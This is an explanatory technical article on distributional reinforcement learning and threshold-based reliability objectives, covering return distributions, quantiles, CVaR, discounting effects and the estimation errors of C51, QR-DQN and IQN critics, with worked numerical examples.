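# Distributional reinforcement learning and threshold objectives for reliability

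## Returns, return distributions and the reliability question

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions that earns a high total reward. Most methods predict the average total and try to raise it. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole probability distribution of the total, meaning how likely each possible total is. People who need a reliable system have reason to want this prediction, because they usually set a threshold that nearly every run must meet, either a minimum total or success at the task.

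### States, actions, rewards and critics

In the standard formulation, the agent acts in a Markov decision process. At each step it observes a state (such as its position in a road network), picks an action (which road to take), and receives a numerical reward and a new state, both of which can be random. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, and a rollout is one complete run of a policy from a starting state.

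The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.5, a reward of 8 that arrives three steps from now adds 1 to the return. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. If a task ends, γ can be 1, and the return is the total reward.

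The same policy started in the same state earns different returns on different runs because of chance. The classical summary of these returns is the mean, Q(x, a), which is the average return after taking action a in state x and following the policy from then on. A critic is a learned function that predicts some property of the future return from a state and an action, which in most reinforcement learning is Q.

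A critic could learn by waiting for each rollout to finish and recording the return. That is slow when rollouts are long, so most critics bootstrap. They rely on an equation due to the mathematician Richard Bellman, which ties the value of one state to the value of the next:

$$Q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\, Q(x',a')\right]$$

Here x′ and a′ are the next state and action. Suppose the critic predicts 10, the agent then collects a reward of 2, and the critic predicts 6 at the next state. With γ = 0.5 the target is 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5, and training lowers the prediction from 10 part of the way towards 5. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) describes this as having to "learn a guess from a guess", a phrase borrowed from the field's standard textbook. Because the target is partly a prediction, an error at one state carries over to the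 states that lead to it.

In a small problem, the critic can be a table with one entry per state and action. A video game has far more possible screens than any table could hold, so a neural network replaces the table, a method called function approximation. Training the network on one screen also changes its predictions for similar screens, which lets the agent learn about screens it has never seen. However, the prediction for one state then depends partly on data from other states, which may be less similar than they look.

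### What a return distribution is

The return distribution gives the probabilities of all possible returns from a state under a fixed policy. The slides *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Munos, Bellemare and colleagues, 2019) illustrate it with a coin game. At every step a fair coin pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the discount factor γ is ½. The return is the first payoff, plus half the second, plus a quarter of the third, and so on, so the flips are the digits of the return in binary. Heads, tails, heads and then only tails gives 1.25. The return is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, with a mean of 1.

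There are two standard ways to read such a distribution. The cumulative distribution function, F(y), gives the probability that the return is at most y. In the coin game F(y) = y/2, so the chance of a return of 0.5 or less is 25%. A quantile does the reverse, giving the return below which a given fraction of outcomes falls. In the coin game the median is 1 and the 1% quantile is 0.02.

The threshold probability is the chance that the return is at least some chosen value c. For the coin game it is 1 − c/2, so a player who needs at least 1.8 succeeds one time in ten. In general, it is 1 minus the probability of a return strictly below c, because a return of exactly c counts as a success. Counting exact returns makes no difference in the coin game, but it matters in a task that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, where c = 1 and every success has a return of exactly 1.

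A return distribution always belongs to a policy. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses "return distribution function" for the function that assigns a return distribution to every state-action pair under a fixed policy. Bellemare and colleagues stress that a return distribution describes the randomness of the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about what that environment is like. If the coin were secretly biased, the flat distribution between 0 and 2 would be wrong, however carefully it was calculated.

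### Why a mean does not settle reliability

Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, has a small numerical example that makes the point better than most modern ones. The discount factor is again ½. From the starting state the agent can take a steady reward of 1.5 at every step for ever, which is worth exactly 3. Or it can wait. Waiting pays nothing, but after each step of it there is a 20% chance of reaching a state that pays 10 at every step for ever. The prize is worth 20 on arrival, and every step of delay halves it. An agent that always waits has this return distribution:

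| Steps of waiting | Return | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20% |
| 2 | 5 | 16% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 12.8% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 10.2% |
| 5 or more | 0.625 or less | 41% |

The waiting policy has a mean return of 10/3, a little above the steady policy's 3, so an agent that maximises the mean will wait. The variance of the return is about 13.9 for the waiting policy and zero for the steady one. If the job requires a return of at least 3, the steady policy always succeeds, but the waiting policy fails in 64% of runs.

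If the steady reward rises from 1.5 to 5/3 per step, both policies have a mean return of 10/3. Comparing means then gives no reason to prefer either policy, but their failure rates are still 0% and 64%.

Considering the variance as well as the mean does not solve the problem. If the job requires a return of 5, the steady policy never succeeds and the waiting policy succeeds 36% of the time, so the high-variance policy is now more reliable. Which policy is better depends on the threshold, and only the full distribution gives the probability of success at every threshold.

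The complaint about averages is old in operations research, which applies mathematics to planning and logistics. Filar, Krass and Ross (1989), in *Percentile Objective Criteria in Limiting Average Markov Control Problems*, warned that a policy with the best expected reward may carry an "unacceptably high probability of low values". The same concern applies wherever a bad run has serious consequences. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses the example of a health system choosing drug combinations, where a good average can hide a few severe reactions. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) uses the example of a traveller who must arrive within a time budget, and who may sensibly take a route with a longer average journey if it makes them late less often.

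### From variances to neural networks

Sobel's main results were formulas for the variance and higher moments of the return, but a lemma proved along the way is already a Bellman equation for the whole distribution. After a first reward of r, the return is at most y exactly when the return from the next state is at most (y − r)/γ, so the distribution at one state follows from the distributions at its successors. The coin game satisfies this equation. The return from the next state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Halving it gives a number uniform between 0 and 1, and adding 0 or 1 with equal chance makes it uniform between 0 and 2 again.

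During the 1990s, operations researchers optimised the threshold probability directly instead of studying the return distribution for its own sake. Examples include White (1993), *Minimising a threshold probability in discounted Markov decision processes*, and Bouakiz and Kebir (1995), *Target-level criterion in Markov decision processes*. Work on return distributions and work on threshold probabilities have continued in parallel since.

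Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2010), in *Nonparametric Return Distribution Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the recursion into a method for estimating the return distribution from experience. They wanted to account for risk. They wrote that standard methods ignore everything about the return except its expectation, and that an agent that knew the distribution could handle many criteria in one framework.

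The deep-learning methods date from 2017, when Bellemare and colleagues built a distributional critic, C51, into a neural-network agent for Atari video games. Quantile-based critics soon followed. These papers had a different aim from Morimura's. Bellemare and colleagues observed that earlier authors had used the distribution only for specific purposes such as risk-aware behaviour, and argued that it deserved a central place in reinforcement learning generally. Their agent learned a distribution and then picked the action with the highest mean. Much of the success that made the field popular was therefore in earning high average scores, which is weak evidence about reliability. The field now has a textbook, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, and new methods continue to appear. One of the latest, *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement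 Learning* (2026), covers learning from several kinds of reward at once.

### Three claims in one

Morimura's argument has become standard teaching. In *Lecture 9* of a university course on reinforcement learning, Poupart (2025) writes that the distributional approach "enables risk sensitive objectives", and lists the probability of a return at or below a given level among them. The approach is attractive because a full return distribution contains the threshold probability for every threshold. Why, then, train a policy on the probability of success at a fixed threshold, when the agent could learn the distribution once and read off whatever is needed later?

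The thought bundles together three claims that need separate treatment, because they differ in kind and one can hold while another fails.

For a fixed policy, the return distribution determines the probability that the return is at least c, which is by definition the total probability of all returns at or above c. This applies only to the exact distribution and the policy it describes.

Another is that an agent can learn the distribution accurately enough. In practice, a neural network estimates the distribution from a finite number of rollouts, mostly by training on its own estimates. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues (2024) ask how many observed transitions it takes to estimate a return distribution well, and whether that is harder than estimating the mean. For reliability, the estimate must also be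 accurate in the tail. Suppose a policy fails once in a thousand runs, and a critic estimates the failure rate as one in two hundred. The true and predicted distributions would be hard to tell apart on a graph. Yet the policy meets a 99.9% reliability requirement, while the critic's estimate of its failure rate is five times what that requirement allows.

The remaining claim is that acting on the distribution yields the most reliable policy. This does not follow from the other two, even with a perfect critic, because the distribution assumes that the agent keeps following its current policy, and acting on the distribution may change that policy. Sobel's example shows this. With the threshold at 1.5 and the steady reward back at its original 1.5 a step, a policy that always waits has a 48.8% chance of reaching the threshold, and a perfect critic of that policy assigns the same probability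 to waiting. But an agent that waits once and then, if unlucky, switches to the steady reward gets 1.5 in the worst case and 10 in the best. Waiting therefore always reaches the threshold if the agent acts correctly afterwards, but the distribution for "always wait" cannot show this.

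## Stating the reliability target

Different formulas for the requirement that a system "nearly always works" can rank two policies differently. Suppose policy A returns 10 with probability 0.99 and −100 otherwise, while policy B returns 10 with probability 0.98 and 9 otherwise. If the job requires a return of at least 10, A succeeds more often, but its failures fall short by 110, compared with 1 for B.

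### Thresholds and quantiles

The simplest objective is the threshold probability itself. The designer picks a level c and looks for the policy with the highest P(G ≥ c), which is how Farhi poses the problem. Contracts and safety rules usually set a tolerated failure rate δ as well:

$$P(G \ge c) \ge 1-\delta$$

A designer can also set δ first and compare policies by their δ-quantile, q_δ, the return that each policy meets or exceeds in all but a fraction δ of runs. Requiring q_δ ≥ c is equivalent to the inequality above, because both limit the probability of a return below c to δ.

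A policy can meet a probability requirement but fail the matching quantile floor when a single return carries a lump of probability, as −100 does for policy A. Exactly 1% of A's runs return less than 10, so A meets the requirement P(G ≥ 10) ≥ 0.99. Its 1% quantile depends on the definition. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) uses the smallest value y for which P(G ≤ y) is at least 1%, which is −100. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) uses the upper end of the values for which P(G ≤ y) is at most 1%, which is 10. So A fails a quantile floor of 10 under the first definition and passes it under the second. The definitions agree when returns are spread smoothly, but when only a few returns are possible, it is safer to state the target as a probability. The inequality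 sign also matters, because Ávila Pires and colleagues write the threshold objective as P(G > c), which does not count a return of exactly c as a success.

Neither the threshold probability nor the quantile reflects how far below c a failure falls. Policy A would keep its 99% even if its bad runs returned −1,000,000. This is appropriate for some tasks. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) recommend the quantile where there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. The designer also doesn't have to choose a numerical penalty for failure. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) warns that adding large negative rewards for bad outcomes can lead to irrational behaviour if the designer chooses them carelessly, and makes it hard to see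 what the algorithm is optimising.

Two jobs can each meet a quantile floor but miss it when combined. For example, if two independent jobs each have a 0.9% chance of losing 100, either job alone meets a 99% requirement of no loss, but together they produce at least one loss in 1.8% of cases and miss the requirement. Rigter counts this as a formal defect of the quantile as a risk measure, because the combined risk can exceed the sum of the separate risks.

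### The size of a failure

If the size of the miss matters, one option is the expected shortfall below c:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c-G)^+\right]$$

Here (x)⁺ means x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Below a level of 10, A's shortfall is 0.01 × 110 = 1.1 and B's is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. A 1% chance of missing by 110 has the same expected shortfall as missing by 1.1 every time. The criterion therefore fits cases where someone can make up a deficit at proportional cost, for example from a reserve fund. (Finance writers often use "expected shortfall" as a name for CVaR, which is a different quantity.)

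CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst fraction δ of outcomes. It has a second formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, which builds it out of expected shortfalls:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(G)=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\eta-G)^+\right]\right\}$$

The best η is the δ-quantile, and the subtracted term lowers the value from that quantile to the average of the worst δ fraction of outcomes. For A at the 5% level, η = 10 gives 10 − 1.1/0.05 = −12. Averaging the worst 5% of A's runs directly gives the same answer, since they consist of the 1% that return −100 and another 4% drawn from the runs that return 10. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, the abstract of a talk, describes how CVaR "splits the atom" of probability at the quantile.

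| Criterion | Policy A | Policy B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(G ≥ 10) | 99% | 98% | A |
| P(G ≥ 9) | 99% | 100% | B |
| Mean | 8.9 | 9.98 | B |
| Expected shortfall below 10 | 1.1 | 0.02 | B |
| 1% CVaR | −100 | 9 | B |
| 5% CVaR | −12 | 9.6 | B |

A floor on CVaR is stricter than a floor on the quantile. The average of the worst 1% of outcomes cannot exceed the best outcome among them, which is the 1% quantile. So if the 1% CVaR is at least c, the return is at least c in at least 99% of runs. The converse is false, since A reaches 10 in 99% of runs but has a 1% CVaR of −100. A designer who needs only the threshold probability can still require a CVaR of at least c to be safe, but this may be much stricter than necessary. For example, if c is the largest possible return, the worst 1% can average c only if no run fails. A policy that fails once in a thousand runs would then miss the CVaR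 floor, even though its failure rate is a tenth of what the 99% requirement allows.

Ávila Pires and colleagues write each of these criteria as the average of a function f of the margin G − c. For the threshold probability, f is 1 when the margin is positive and 0 otherwise. For the shortfall, f is the margin when it is negative and 0 otherwise. CVaR uses the same f as the shortfall, but the optimiser also chooses the level c. The choice of f affects whether dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its last step, can find the best policy.

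CVaR can apply to the whole run or separately to each step, and the two versions can give different values. Rigter gives a two-step example with four equally likely final costs, of which the worst two are 2 and 4. The 50% CVaR of the total cost is their average, 3. Applying the 50% CVaR separately at each step gives 4, because it assumes the worse outcome both times. A reliability requirement normally concerns whole runs, so the CVaR of the total cost is the relevant version.

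### Constraints and certainty

Often the designer cares about the average but also wants to limit failures. Chow and colleagues derive training algorithms that minimise the expected total cost subject to a cap on the probability that a second total, which may measure something different, reaches a dangerous level. For example, a delivery robot could minimise average travel time with a cap on the chance of serious damage.

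Under this formulation, the choice between A and B depends on the cap. If P(G < 10) must be at most 1%, only A qualifies, with a mean of 8.9. At a cap of 2%, B also qualifies and is chosen for its higher mean of 9.98. At 0.5% neither qualifies and the problem has no solution, whereas maximising the threshold probability always produces a ranking. The formulation also doesn't reward failing less often than the cap allows, so the optimiser will accept failures up to the cap for a slightly higher mean.

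Setting δ = 0 requires success with probability one, so a policy that fails even once in a billion runs misses the target. Without a deadline, a policy can meet this target and still take a long time to succeed. In Sobel's example, an agent that always waits reaches the prize with probability one, but it has an 11% chance of still waiting after ten steps.

It can also be hard to tell whether a target can be met with certainty. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes a single-state task in which the agent in effect picks 0 or 1 at every step, and the discounted sum must exactly equal a given number with probability one. This is easy for γ = ½, since the picks are binary digits, but the paper said that solving it for discount factors in general would need an important breakthrough.

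### What discounting does to a threshold

A user who needs a total reward of 10 needs an undiscounted return of 10. Suppose A and B collect their rewards immediately, except that A's bad runs start with 10 and then lose 110 in an accident 500 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the accident has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066. The discounted return of a bad run is then about 9.28 instead of −100, and A matches or beats B on every row of the table. Its 1% CVaR is 9.28, against 9 for B. A perfect critic of discounted returns would output these values, although the accidents would be as frequent and severe as before.

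Moving γ closer to 1 delays the problem without removing it. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that even for γ = 0.999 the discount weight is close to zero by 6,000 steps, so later rewards have almost no effect on the risk assessment. A discounted limit on failures has the same weakness. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the resulting guarantee "near-term".

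Discounting can also reverse a ranking completely. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) studies an agent on a grid that must commit to one of six cells, with γ = 0.8. One cell pays a certain 20, which is multiplied by 0.8⁷. A more distant cell pays 40 or 30 with equal chance, multiplied by 0.8¹¹. If the user needs a payment of at least 30, the distant cell always succeeds and the nearer one always fails. If the threshold is instead a discounted return of 4, the result is reversed, because the nearer cell returns 4.19 and the distant one at most 3.44. When Moghimi and colleagues kept the risk criterion fixed and replaced γ with a hyperbolic discount, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t), the best cell changed under all three criteria they tried. They conclude that a designer should set impatience and risk aversion separately.

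Discounting sometimes reflects a real difference in how much early and late costs matter. Chow and colleagues discount when they constrain CVaR, because early costs matter more in finance and marketing, but they set γ = 1 when they limit failure probability, because in safety engineering a future threat is often as important as a present one. Elsewhere, the discount is often just a training convenience. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes that most agents optimise discounted returns, while researchers evaluate them on undiscounted ones.

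### Success rewards and completion times

In one common case a discounted threshold does have a clear meaning. Let the agent receive a single reward of 1 when it succeeds, at step T, and nothing otherwise. Then G = γᵀ, or 0 if it never succeeds, and

$$G \ge c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad T \le \frac{\ln c}{\ln \gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, finishing within 100 steps means G ≥ 0.366. Each positive return corresponds to exactly one completion time, and a return of 0 means never finishing, so the return distribution gives the probability of meeting any deadline. Off-by-one errors are easy to make because papers define the return differently. *C-Learning* (Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, 2020) writes it as γᵀ⁻¹ instead of γᵀ, so the same threshold of 0.366 corresponds to a deadline of 101 steps.

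The mean of this return blends success with speed. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time, in 10 steps, and another always succeeds, in 50 steps. With γ = 0.99 their mean returns are 0.72 and 0.61, so an agent that maximises the mean picks the policy that fails one time in five. In *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) consider systems that must reach a target before entering an unsafe region, such as aircraft that must arrive without a collision. They show that the mean of the discounted success reward equals the probability of reaching the target before a random deadline, which has a chance of 1 − γ of arriving at each step. With γ = 0.99 that chance is 1% a step, and few users have a deadline of this kind.

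This bias towards speed shows up in practice. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to carry out tasks across several applications, such as changing a set of alarms. When they discounted the returns used to credit each turn, the runs became shorter and the agents failed more of the hard tasks. Undiscounted returns did better at all three model sizes. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately uses discounting to shorten language models' reasoning, but lowers γ below 1 only as far as it can without reducing undiscounted accuracy.

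Naderian and colleagues maximize the probability of reaching a goal within h steps instead of a discounted value. They argue that people can interpret h more easily than γ. The probability also separates actions more sharply. If the best action leads to the goal in 5 steps and another leads there in 7, their discounted values are 0.951 and 0.932, while their probabilities of arriving within 5 steps are 1 and 0.

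With γ = 1 and no deadline, the return is 1 or 0. Its mean is the probability of success, so an ordinary critic already predicts the threshold probability, and learning the full distribution adds no information about reliability.

### Pass/fail tasks and dense rewards

Some tasks are pass/fail by nature. In AppWorld, the test environment that Ma and colleagues used, a program checks facts at the end of the run, such as whether an alarm is set for the requested time. The designer doesn't have to choose a score threshold for such tasks, but must still decide what counts as one success. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios and counts a scenario as complete only if every task in it is complete. On the easier of two test sets, the smallest model that Ma and colleagues trained with their method completed 71.5% of tasks but 48.9% of scenarios.

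Designers often add dense rewards, which are given during a run, to help such agents learn. Ma and colleagues rerun the checks after every turn and reward progress, so that a successful run scores 1.5 and a failed run at most 0.5. Any threshold between those two scores recovers the original pass/fail test exactly, but the mean score can favor a less reliable agent. An agent that always passes nine checks out of ten and never finishes would average 0.45, while one that finishes a quarter of the time and otherwise achieves nothing would average 0.375. Maximizing the mean score and maximizing the success rate have the same best policy when some policy always succeeds, but they can rank imperfect policies differently.

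In other tasks the dense reward is what the user cares about, such as money earned or energy saved, and the designer adds a threshold to it. The threshold is partly arbitrary, and a small change in it can reverse which policy ranks higher, as it does for A and B between 9 and 10. Unless something outside the task fixes the level, such as a debt that is due, it is worth comparing policies at several levels before choosing one.

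## Learning a return distribution step by step

Once a designer has set a threshold, a distributional critic must estimate the probability that the return reaches it. The critic stores each return distribution as a short list of numbers, which it learns from single steps of experience. Both the short list and the single-step learning cause errors in the estimated probability, and these errors differ between algorithms.

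### The distributional Bellman equation

The ordinary Bellman equation replaces everything that may happen after a step with one average. The distributional version keeps the possible outcomes apart:

$$G(x,a)\overset{D}{=}R+\gamma\,G(X',A')$$

The notation is the same as in the ordinary equation, except that G(x, a) is the whole random return after action a in state x, and the D means that the two sides have the same distribution. Sobel's lemma is the same statement in terms of cumulative probabilities.

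The equation takes the return distribution of each possible next state, multiplies its values by γ, adds the reward, and averages the resulting distributions, weighting each by the probability of its next state. For example, suppose an action gives no reward and is equally likely to lead to a state whose return is always 0 or one whose return is always 10. With γ = 1, the ordinary equation gives a value of 5, while the distributional equation gives a 50% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of 10.

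A computer cannot store every possible distribution exactly, and each update can add more possible returns. If ten next states each have two possible returns, the current state may have twenty. Practical algorithms therefore choose a limited form, such as a fixed number of atoms (return values that each have a probability), and approximate every updated distribution in that form, a step called projection.

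### C51: learned probabilities on a fixed grid

C51 stores 51 probabilities on a fixed grid of return values from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. This kind of critic output is called a categorical head. For each action, the network outputs a score for every grid value, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Bellemare and colleagues train the network on observed transitions, each consisting of a state x, an action a, a reward r and a next state x′. One update works as follows.

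1. At x′, compute the mean of each action's predicted distribution and pick the action with the highest mean. To evaluate a fixed policy, use that policy's action instead.
2. Move every grid value z to r + γz, together with its probability. Any value that lands outside the grid goes to the nearest end.
3. Split the probability of each moved value between the two grid values on either side, giving more to the closer one. A value y between neighbours z₁ and z₂ gives z₁ the fraction (z₂ − y)/(z₂ − z₁) and z₂ the rest.
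4. Adjust the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ, where mᵢ is the projected target probability of the i-th grid value and pᵢ is the network's prediction at (x, a). The loss is lowest when the two agree.

An older copy of the network supplies the predictions at x′, so the target doesn't shift with every adjustment.

Suppose the grid is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, and the critic predicts a return at the next state of 0 with probability 25%, 2 with 50% and 3 with 25%. Multiplying each return by γ and adding the reward gives 1, 2.8 and 3.7. The 1 is already on the grid, so its 25% stays there. The 2.8 lies four-fifths of the way from 2 to 3, so 40 of its 50 percentage points go to 3 and the other 10 go to 2. Of the 25 points at 3.7, 7.5 go to 3 and 17.5 go to 4.

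| Return | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3 | 3.7 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target before projection | 25% | – | 50% | – | 25% | – |
| Target after projection | 25% | 10% | – | 47.5% | – | 17.5% |

Suppose the critic currently assigns 20% probability to each of the five grid values. A gradient step changes each score in proportion to the target probability minus the predicted one. If the scores are stored in a table and the step size is 1, the new predictions for 0 to 4 are 16%, 21%, 18%, 26% and 19%. The projection keeps the target's mean at 2.575 but raises its variance from 0.96 to 1.09, because it splits probability from a single point between neighboring grid values.

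The cross-entropy loss ignores how far apart two returns are. The Wasserstein distance, the average gap between two distributions' quantiles, takes this into account, but Bellemare and colleagues rejected it as a loss because a critic cannot learn from single samples with it. For example, a policy might succeed in 90% of runs, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the critic predicts a success probability μ. The distance from the prediction is 1 − μ after a successful run and μ after a failed one. On average it is 0.9(1 − μ) + 0.1μ = 0.9 − 0.8μ, which is smallest at μ = 1, so training would push the predicted failure rate to zero. The average cross-entropy on the same runs is lowest at μ = 0.9, the true success rate.

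### QR-DQN: learned values at fixed levels

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, swapped the fixed and learned parts. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, gives each of N atoms the same probability, 1/N, and learns where the atoms lie. They used N = 200 for Atari games. QR-DQN needs no grid, so the designer doesn't have to guess the range of returns in advance.

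Each atom stands for a slice of 1/N of the outcomes, ordered from worst to best. The point with the smallest average distance to a set of outcomes is their median, so the best place for an atom is the middle of its slice. The i-th atom should therefore be the quantile at level

$$\tau_i=\frac{2i-1}{2N}$$

With N = 4, the levels are 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. The critic learns them with the quantile regression loss. For a predicted value θ and a sampled target y, the loss is

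$$\rho_\tau(y-\theta)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-\theta) & \text{if } y\ge\theta\\ (1-\tau)\,(\theta-y) & \text{if } y<\theta\end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.01, a target below the prediction adds 99 times as much loss per unit of distance as one above it. The average loss is smallest when the prediction θ is the τ-quantile of the targets. Raising θ slightly increases the loss by 1 − τ per unit for the fraction F(θ) of targets below it and reduces the loss by τ per unit for the remaining 1 − F(θ). The average loss therefore changes at a rate of (1 − τ)F(θ) − τ(1 − F(θ)) = F(θ) − τ, which is zero exactly when a fraction τ of the targets lies below θ.

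A gradient step on this loss gives the update rule of quantile temporal-difference learning, the version of the algorithm that keeps its values in a table:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i+\alpha\left(\tau_i-\text{fraction of targets below }\theta_i\right)$$

Each atom j at the next state gives a target r + γθⱼ(x′), and α is the step size. For the transition in the C51 example, four equally weighted atoms at 0, 2, 2 and 3 represent the next-state distribution exactly, and the targets are 1, 2.8, 2.8 and 3.7. With α = 0.4 and current values of 0, 1.5, 2 and 4, one update makes the following changes.

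| Level | Current value | Targets below it | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0 | 0 of 4 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 37.5% | 1.5 | 1 of 4 | +0.05 | 1.55 |
| 62.5% | 2 | 1 of 4 | +0.15 | 2.15 |
| 87.5% | 4 | 4 of 4 | −0.05 | 3.95 |

If the targets stayed the same, repeated updates with shrinking steps would bring the four values to the unprojected target of 1, 2.8, 2.8 and 3.7. An update depends on whether each target is above or below the prediction, not on how far away it is, so a target just below the prediction lowers it as much as a target of −100 does. For the lowest of 200 atoms, at a level of 0.25%, one target below the prediction pulls it down as much as 399 targets above it push it up.

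QR-DQN's best-scoring version smooths the loss. The quantile Huber loss is quadratic for gaps smaller than a constant κ, which Dabney and colleagues set to 1, and linear beyond that. The smoothing matters little when returns run into the hundreds. However, in a pass/fail task with returns of 1 and 0, no gap exceeds 1, so the loss is quadratic throughout and its minimum is not a quantile. For a policy that succeeds in 90% of runs, the value that this loss produces at level τ, one step before the end, is

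$$\theta(\tau)=\frac{0.9\,\tau}{0.9\,\tau+0.1\,(1-\tau)}$$

At τ = 0.5 this is 0.9, although the true median is 1. No atom reaches 1, so the estimate of P(G ≥ 1) is zero. Moving the threshold to 0.5 gives the correct 90% at that state. One step earlier, the estimate is wrong again because the critic trains on its own smoothed values. Even with γ = 1 and a deterministic extra step, the estimated failure rate drops from 10% to about 5.7%. The unsmoothed loss avoids this problem, and a success reward of 100 instead of 1 greatly reduces it.

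### IQN: sampled levels

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, removed the fixed levels. Their network, IQN, takes a level τ as an extra input and outputs the return at that level, so one network represents the whole quantile curve. Each update draws one set of random levels between 0 and 1 for the prediction and another for the target, then applies the quantile Huber loss to every pair. IQN's accuracy depends on the size of the network and the amount of training, not on the number of atoms.

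IQN expands τ into 64 cosines, cos(πiτ) for i from 0 to 63, and passes them through a separate layer, as *DFAC Framework* (2021) describes. It then multiplies the network's features of the state by that layer's output.

QR-DQN and IQN can learn a lower value at a higher quantile level, because neither method enforces the order of the quantiles. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes variants that do, as well as IEQN, which extends IQN by learning quantiles together with expectiles. Expectiles minimise an asymmetric squared loss like the one that QR-DQN's smoothing produces on pass/fail returns.

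### Reading off the threshold probability

With a categorical head, P(G ≥ c) is the sum of the probabilities on grid values of at least c. With a quantile head, it is the fraction of the N atoms that are at least c. With IQN, the designer can estimate it by feeding in many random quantile levels and taking the fraction of outputs that are at least c.

The worked transition shows how much the choice of head can matter. Before projection, the target has a 25% chance of a return of at least 3. The four quantile atoms also give 25%, but the categorical target gives 47.5% + 17.5% = 65%.

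The quantile head has a different weakness. Its probability estimate can only be a multiple of 1/N, and its lowest atom is at quantile level 1/(2N). A failure with probability below 1/(2N) therefore doesn't show up in the estimate, even when the critic has learned every atom perfectly.

| Equal atoms | Step in the estimated failure rate | Failure rates that appear as zero |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1.96% | below 0.98% |
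| 200 | 0.5% | below 0.25% |
| 500 | 0.2% | below 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | below 0.05% |

Suppose a policy must succeed in 99.9% of runs. With 200 equally weighted atoms, a policy that fails in 0.24% of runs has an estimated failure rate of zero, although it fails 2.4 times as often as allowed. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* proves that no training loss can prevent this kind of error. Any N equally weighted atoms give an event with probability p below 1/(2N) either zero probability or more than 2p. A designer who compares the estimate with a tolerated failure rate will therefore make the wrong decision for a range of tolerances. For example, with a true failure rate of 0.1% and 200 atoms, an estimate of 0 wrongly passes the policy at a tolerance of 0.05%, and an estimate of 0.5% wrongly rejects it at a tolerance of 0.2%.

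A categorical head can put any probability, such as 0.1%, on a grid value. Its errors come from the positions of the values. If a return is certain to be 5.4 and the grid consists of whole numbers, the projection puts 0.6 at 5 and 0.4 at 6. The estimate of P(G ≥ c) is then 0.4 both at c = 5.2, where the truth is 1, and at c = 5.5, where the truth is 0. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* gives the general rule that the projected cumulative probability at a grid value equals the average of the true one over the interval up to the next grid value. So for every c above 5 and up to 6, a single projection gives the same estimate, which is the average of the true success probability over thresholds between 5 and 6.

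Bootstrapping repeats the projection at every step, and the errors build up. For example, a task might have no randomness and give a reward of 5 on its last action, with γ = 0.9 and the whole-number grid.

| Steps before the last action | True return | Probability at 2 | at 3 | at 4 | at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | – | – | – | 100% |
| 1 | 4.5 | – | – | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 4.05 | – | 20% | 55% | 25% |
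| 3 | 3.645 | 6% | 36% | 45.5% | 12.5% |

Three steps before the last action, the return is certain to be at least 3, yet the categorical head gives a 6% chance of a return below 3. Its mean is still exactly right in every row. A quantile head would place all its atoms on the true return each time. The categorical head's smearing also happens in practice. Atari games are almost deterministic, but Bellemare and colleagues found that C51's learned distributions often looked close to bell curves, and attributed this to the discretisation.

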